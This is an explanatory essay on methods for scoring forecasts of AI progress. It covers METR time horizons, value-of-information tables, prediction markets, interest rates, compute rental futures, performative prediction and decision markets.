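Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree on what the scores mean. In its example, Erdil expects full automation much later than Lifland does, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to it. Even many correct forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle that disagreement.

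### Scoring a continuous measure

Unlike a yes-or-no milestone, which gives no information until it arrives, a steadily rising quantity gives a result each time it is measured. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for new models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

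In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours, and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. A yes-or-no question about automating all coding would not have given such an early signal.

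The 95% confidence interval for the February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That covers Cotra's whole range of 15 to 40, so a similar estimate in December would not have shown whether the forecast was too high, too low or right. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so neither 24 hours nor 100 hours can be scored properly without harder ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models.

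The measure can also change after people make their forecasts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The forecast can be unclear too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress on the 80% horizon to be 1.04 times as fast as one *AI 2027* trajectory and 0.66 times as fast as another, which they had originally published with an error.

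The larger problem for scoring decisions is that few users have a payoff that depends on a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an AI that makes human programmers dispensable, or whether any finite horizon would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a company could have an excellent forecast of METR's measure and still badly misjudge how much work AI would take over.

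### Scoring each renewal

Decisions that depend on a one-time milestone may recur every quarter, as when an AI company orders computing capacity or a tenant renews a lease. Scoring each decision using the forecast that was current when the money was committed gives the user a running total of regret. Metaculus instead averages the scores of a changing forecast, weighting each by how long that forecast stood. But a buyer who places an order on 1 April should care about the forecast on that day, not the one that stood for most of the quarter.

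Renewals produce more scores without producing as many independent trials. Suppose a company can protect itself for three months at a time at a cost of 1, and will lose 20 if a milestone arrives while it is unprotected. One forecaster gives a 2% chance of arrival in each quarter, and another gives 10%. The cost–loss ratio is 0.05, so the company never buys protection on the slow forecast and always buys it on the fast one:

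| Milestone arrives in | Total cost, slow forecast | Total cost, fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12th quarter | 20 | 12 |
| 30th quarter | 20 | 30 |

The scorer has 12 or 30 quarterly results, but a single date determines which forecaster comes out ahead.

Orders for computing capacity are better suited to this method, because demand changes every quarter whether or not a milestone arrives. But the forecasts behind them still overlap. A company that places an order every quarter for five years makes 20 orders, but if each is based on a forecast two years ahead, those five years contain only two and a half separate forecast periods. A surge in demand would affect the scores of eight orders in a row. Lerch and colleagues note that even ideal forecasters have correlated scores when their forecasts overlap, so a statistical test has to allow for that correlation. The scores would also measure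 how well the company forecast demand, which depends on its customers and competitors as well as on what AI can do.

### Scoring before the outcome

A scorer who can't wait for the milestone can instead estimate the value of information, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its work on conditional trees. Forecasters identify earlier events that would change their estimate of a distant one, and say how much each would change it.

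Suppose a user gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving by 2035 and has a cost–loss ratio of 0.2. Without more information, the user stays unprotected and expects to lose 0.15 of the amount at risk. The user can wait for the answer to one of two questions that will resolve by the end of 2027:

| | Chance of "yes" | Milestone's probability after "yes" | After "no" | Expected cost | Value of information |
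|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 25% | 45% | 5% | 0.0875 | 0.0625 |
| Question 2 | 50% | 18% | 12% | 0.15 | 0 |

A "yes" to question 1 would lead the user to buy protection, so knowing the answer is worth 6.25% of the amount at risk. Neither answer to question 2 would change the decision. A funder could use a table like this today to choose which question to pay forecasters to work on.

The figures in the table are also forecasts, and most of them will go untested for years. The scorer can check the 25% in 2027. If the answer is "no", the scorer must wait until 2035 to check the 5% and can never check the 45%. A forecaster who exaggerates the difference between the "yes" and "no" forecasts will therefore make a question look more valuable, and the exaggeration may never be tested.

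A user may also need to know what an action would cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. For example, if governments pass emergency AI rules mainly when danger is already high, disasters could be more likely in years with such rules, even if the rules prevent some of them. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

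The institute is now testing forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, so they can observe the whole range of outcomes and measure what the decision caused. AI milestones don't allow such repeated trials. These tests can show whether a forecaster handles cause and effect well in the game, but there are very few trials for testing whether the same skill carries over to AI policy.

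## Is there a market price to score AI forecasts against?

When traders score an electricity price forecast by a battery's profit, the published price determines the payoff, because the owner buys and sells at that price. Anyone can use yesterday's prices as a competing forecast. The forecast being scored doesn't affect the price, because a small battery's trades don't move it.

AI milestones have no price that does all three. The nearest candidates are prediction market prices, AI company share prices, long-term interest rates and rental prices for AI chips.

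### Prediction markets

A prediction-market contract usually pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore suggests that traders put the probability at about 30%, so the price is an obvious reference forecast.

Prediction market prices are easiest to trust when the deadline is close. On 5 December 2026, Macro Markets, a site that displays Polymarket odds, showed a 99% chance that the average rent for Nvidia's H200 chip in December would be above $5 an hour, and a 67% chance that it would be above $6. The month had already begun, so traders could see some of the rents that would make up the average.

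Market prices are harder to use for distant deadlines because traders have to tie up their money. If an exchange pays no interest on deposits and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth at most $1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 61 cents, today, even to someone certain of winning. The price can stay well below the probability traders assign to the event.

The milestone may also change what a dollar is worth. Suppose traders give it a 30% chance but expect to be so rich if it arrives that an extra dollar would then be worth only half as much to them. Ignoring interest, they would pay:

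(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 18 cents

Someone who read that price as a probability would think the traders expected slower progress than they do. A contract on human extinction would be an even worse guide, because no one would be alive to collect the payout.

Even a perfect market price would supply only the rival forecast, not how much is at stake in each decision. The contract pays every winner the same dollar, but the call-centre company cares about rent on an empty building and the legislature cares about preventing a disaster.

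### Shares in AI companies

Many people trade shares every day, with real money and no deadline, but a share price measures the profits investors expect a company to earn for its shareholders, discounted for time and risk. If a company would otherwise be worthless, a 20% chance of a milestone that would make it worth $10 trillion gives it the same value today as a 40% chance of one that would make it worth $5 trillion. A rise in the price could mean investors expect the milestone sooner, or that they expect less competition or lower taxes once it arrives.

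The stock market as a whole is not a clearer guide. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected transformative AGI, companies that supply or complement it would gain value, while companies it could replace would lose value. A broad index contains both kinds of company, so it could rise or fall.

### Long-term interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024) that the price to watch is the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Less saving means that borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a simple version of the standard model:

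Real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × growth rate

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, *γ* equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. It would also be 11% if growth stayed at 2% and AI brought an 8% yearly chance of extinction. The rate can therefore be evidence that investors expect something drastic, but not of whether they expect it to be good or bad.

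The authors present data from many countries in which higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. In a January 2023 essay, they concluded from low rates at the time that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* makes much the same argument from interest rates and asset prices.

Critics reply that rates move for many other reasons, including government borrowing. AI itself can push rates up before any milestone arrives, as companies borrow to build data centres. It may also push them down, if people who expect AI to take their jobs save more. Critics also doubt that investors who expect extinction would bet on it. The usual answer is that these investors could profit long before extinction, as soon as other investors agreed with them and bond prices fell.

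*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, contrary to what a simple reading of the theory would suggest. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

Even if the theory is right, a single yield doesn't show when investors expect transformative AI to arrive. Suppose the real rate is 3% a year until it arrives and 11% afterwards. If investors are sure it will arrive in exactly 20 years, a 30-year bond will yield about (20 × 3% + 10 × 11%) ÷ 30 = 5.7%. The yield will be the same if they see a 69% chance of arrival in ten years and a 31% chance that it never arrives, assuming they price the bond at its probability-weighted average value. A 20-year bond would distinguish these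 beliefs, since it would yield 3% under the first and 5.4% under the second. With real bonds, a scorer would also have to remove everything else that affects yields, and any error in doing so would affect the forecaster's score.

Interest rates partly determine the payoff for an AI safety funder choosing between spending now and investing for later, because they set how much the invested money will grow.

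### Rents for AI chips

The rental price of AI chips is the closest match to an electricity price. Owners rent out computing capacity by the hour and, as with electricity, can't store what goes unused.

CME Group (2026), which runs several US futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch two futures contracts on 5 October, pending regulatory review. Futures let buyers and sellers fix a price now for a later date. One contract would track the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip and the other for its newer B200, using indexes from the company Silicon Data. Each would cover a month's rent.

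The launch was delayed. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), extended its review to 9 November because of "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). On 4 November, CME agreed to at least 60 more days of review, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is now unlikely to start before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026, in Chinese), which cites the Financial Times and The Information. Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026) reports that other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November.

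The prediction market Kalshi had started earlier, using its markets in July to publish expected chip rents from one week to one year ahead (中财网, 2026, *Kalshi重磅推出AI算力远期曲线 GPU租金未来价格可预判*). CME's chief executive objected that his own contracts faced a long review while Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap its price tracker over national security concerns (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*). In October, Kalshi was still arguing for compute derivatives, with separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*).

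If futures start trading, they will let a scorer treat a forecast of chip rents much like a forecast of electricity prices. Suppose a company will need 1,000 chips for a month next year and can either fix the rent at $6 an hour per chip or wait. A forecaster says the rent will be $8, so the company fixes the rent. The market rent turns out to be $7. Over the month's 730 hours, the forecast saves the company 1,000 × 730 × $1 = $730,000 compared with waiting.

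A timeline forecast is harder to score this way, because a milestone can raise or lower rents. An AI that could do the work of an expert would make an hour on a chip more valuable. But the same AI might get more work out of each chip, or help design a chip that made the H100 obsolete. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites the economist Federico Bandi's point that the price reflects both the costs of chips, energy and data centres and the value of training and running models. A power shortage could raise rents without any progress in AI.

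The planned CME contracts would also extend no more than three years ahead. They could help score forecasts that AI will outperform human researchers in 2027, but would be little help in scoring Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

The index also has to be reliable, because scoring forecasts against a manipulated price might favor whoever predicted the manipulation. The CFTC notes that companies negotiate most chip rents privately and that large firms may be able to influence the price. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the startup Compute Desk, told the regulator that indexes based on short-term rentals were likely to attract manipulation, because those markets are small and cheap to move. Compute Desk has an interest in the question because it is developing its own price indexes, but Tomasz Piskorski of Columbia Business School raised a similar concern about related companies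 trading with each other to create an impression of demand.

Large buyers can move the price without meaning to. When an AI company rents a whole data centre, as Anthropic did, less capacity is left for everyone else. A scorer therefore can't assume that rents would have been the same if the company had followed another forecast, as they could for a small battery and the price of electricity.

### Does comparing forecasters with the market change their ranking?

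A scorer with a suitable market price can subtract the market's score from each forecaster's. The result shows whether the forecaster did better than a free alternative, but it can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions. If *A* and *B* are two forecasters' average scores and *M* is the market's, then:

(*A* − *M*) − (*B* − *M*) = *A* − *B*

Trading profit can change the ranking. Suppose the market gives two milestones a 50% chance each, and only the first arrives:

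| | Milestone 1 (arrived) | Milestone 2 (didn't) | Average Brier score | Difference from market | Profit from one contract on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| Forecaster A | 45% | 5% | 0.1525 | −0.0975 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 55% | 45% | 0.2025 | −0.0475 | $1.00 |

A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.05, with or without the subtraction. But A bet against both milestones, losing 50 cents on the first and winning 50 cents on the second, while B bet correctly on both and made a dollar. Buying a contract at 50 cents is a cost–loss decision with a ratio of 0.5, so ranking the forecasters by profit gives the same order as a user with that ratio would. A earns nothing extra for being much more confident than B about the second milestone.

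The ranking also depends on how much the forecasters bet. If each trades one contract for every percentage point by which they disagree with the market, A makes $20 and B makes $5. But this rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 60% when the price is 50 cents expects to make 10 cents per contract, so they would do best to claim 100% and trade as many contracts as possible.

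The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that avoids this incentive. Each trader moves the price to their own forecast and receives the improvement in the score. With the Brier score, moving the price from *m* to *p* pays:

Profit = (*m* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the milestone arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A trader who ignores later trades expects to do best by stating their true belief. But profits still don't rank forecasters fairly, because they trade at different times. If two people both think the second milestone has a 5% chance, the first to trade moves the price from 50% to 5% and earns 0.2475. The second finds the price already at 5% and earns nothing, despite having an equally good forecast.

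Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's is more useful when forecasters have answered different questions. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.05 on questions where the market scored 0.04, and another has 0.20 on harder questions where the market scored 0.25. Raw scores would rank the first forecaster higher, but only the second did better than the market.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

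AI forecasters may have more influence over what they predict than electricity forecasters, who can't make tomorrow colder by predicting high prices. A widely believed forecast that AGI is near could attract investment that speeds its arrival, or prompt a law that delays it. The effect might be large if the forecaster is famous or many forecasters agree, but one obscure forecaster will have little effect.

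"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the world that results from publishing it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when every forecast is judged against the world that would result from publishing it. The stable and optimal forecasts can be very different.

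Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by a deadline if a famous forecaster says 0%. Every percentage point the forecaster adds draws in enough investment to raise the true chance by 0.8 points:

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

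The only forecast that turns out to be correct is 50%, and it has the worst expected score in the table. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the best expected scores because they make the outcome easier to predict. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can gain by misleading people.

Perdomo and colleagues show that repeatedly updating a forecast leads to the stable forecast if the world doesn't react too strongly. Here, a forecaster who starts at 90% would find that the true chance was 82%, publish that, find that it was now 75.6%, and keep moving towards 50%. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can do this with thousands of loans. Someone forecasting an AI milestone sees only whether it arrived, never the true chance, and so can't learn how the world reacts in the same way.

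Forecasts that prompt people to prevent something cause the opposite problem, because a useful warning may look false. Suppose a dangerous milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a deadline and would do 10 units of harm. A law costing 1 unit would cut the chance to 10%. One forecaster says 60%, and a second says 5%. The legislature believes the first, passes the law, and the milestone doesn't arrive.

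The first forecaster's Brier score of 0.36 is far worse than the second's 0.0025. But following the first forecast had an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 0.6 × 10 = 6 for following the second, so it saved the country 4 units on average.

Market prices can also fail when people act on them. If the same law took effect automatically whenever a prediction market priced the milestone at 30 cents (a 30% chance) or more, no price could be accurate. Any price of 30 cents or more would be too high, because the law would apply and the true chance would be 10%. Any price below 30 cents would be too low, because without the law the true chance would be 60%.

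### Scoring the option nobody chose

The first forecaster could have avoided the bad score by giving two forecasts, 60% without the law and 10% with it. The scorer would then use only the 10%, since the legislature passed the law. But the case for the law rested on the 60%, and nobody will ever find out whether that was right. To calculate the forecast's value, the scorer needs to know what would have happened without the law, and that result is missing, unlike with a battery.

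Ignoring the missing forecast also gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a funder wants a reliable test for dangerous AI abilities built by 2028 and will pay whichever of two teams has the better chance. A forecaster believes that team A has a 50% chance of success and team B has 10%. If the forecaster says so, the funder picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 5% chance, the funder picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.09. The lie improves the forecaster's score because it sends the money to a team that will probably fail, and that failure is easier to predict than A's result.

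*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) proves that when the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest forecast chance of success, the Brier score and other scores that treat success and failure symmetrically don't give a forecaster the right incentives. Decision markets, where many people trade on what would happen under each option, don't solve the problem, because a trader can gain by manipulating the prices if they determine the choice in this way.

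Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way round this in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), but it requires the decision-maker to leave some chance of taking every option. The scorer then divides the score by the probability of the option that was taken. Suppose the funder picks the favourite 90% of the time and the other team 10% of the time. For an honest forecaster who favours A, the expected score is:

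0.9 × (0.25 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 ÷ 0.1) = 0.34

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by changing which team is the favourite. If the forecaster claims that A has a 5% chance, the expected score now rises to 0.54, which is worse.

To keep the forecaster honest this way, the funder must sometimes choose the worse team, which lowers the overall chance of success from 50% to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. Chen and colleagues show that the chance of taking a less favoured option can be as small as the decision-maker likes, as long as it isn't zero. If it were 1%, the chance of success would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. But whenever the less favoured team was chosen, the scorer would multiply the forecaster's score by 100, so a single draw could outweigh years of other results.

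A legislature is unlikely to decide by lottery whether to pass an AI safety law, and it could run the lottery only once. A funder that makes hundreds of small grants could more easily choose a few at random, and it would also learn what happens to projects that the forecasters would have rejected.
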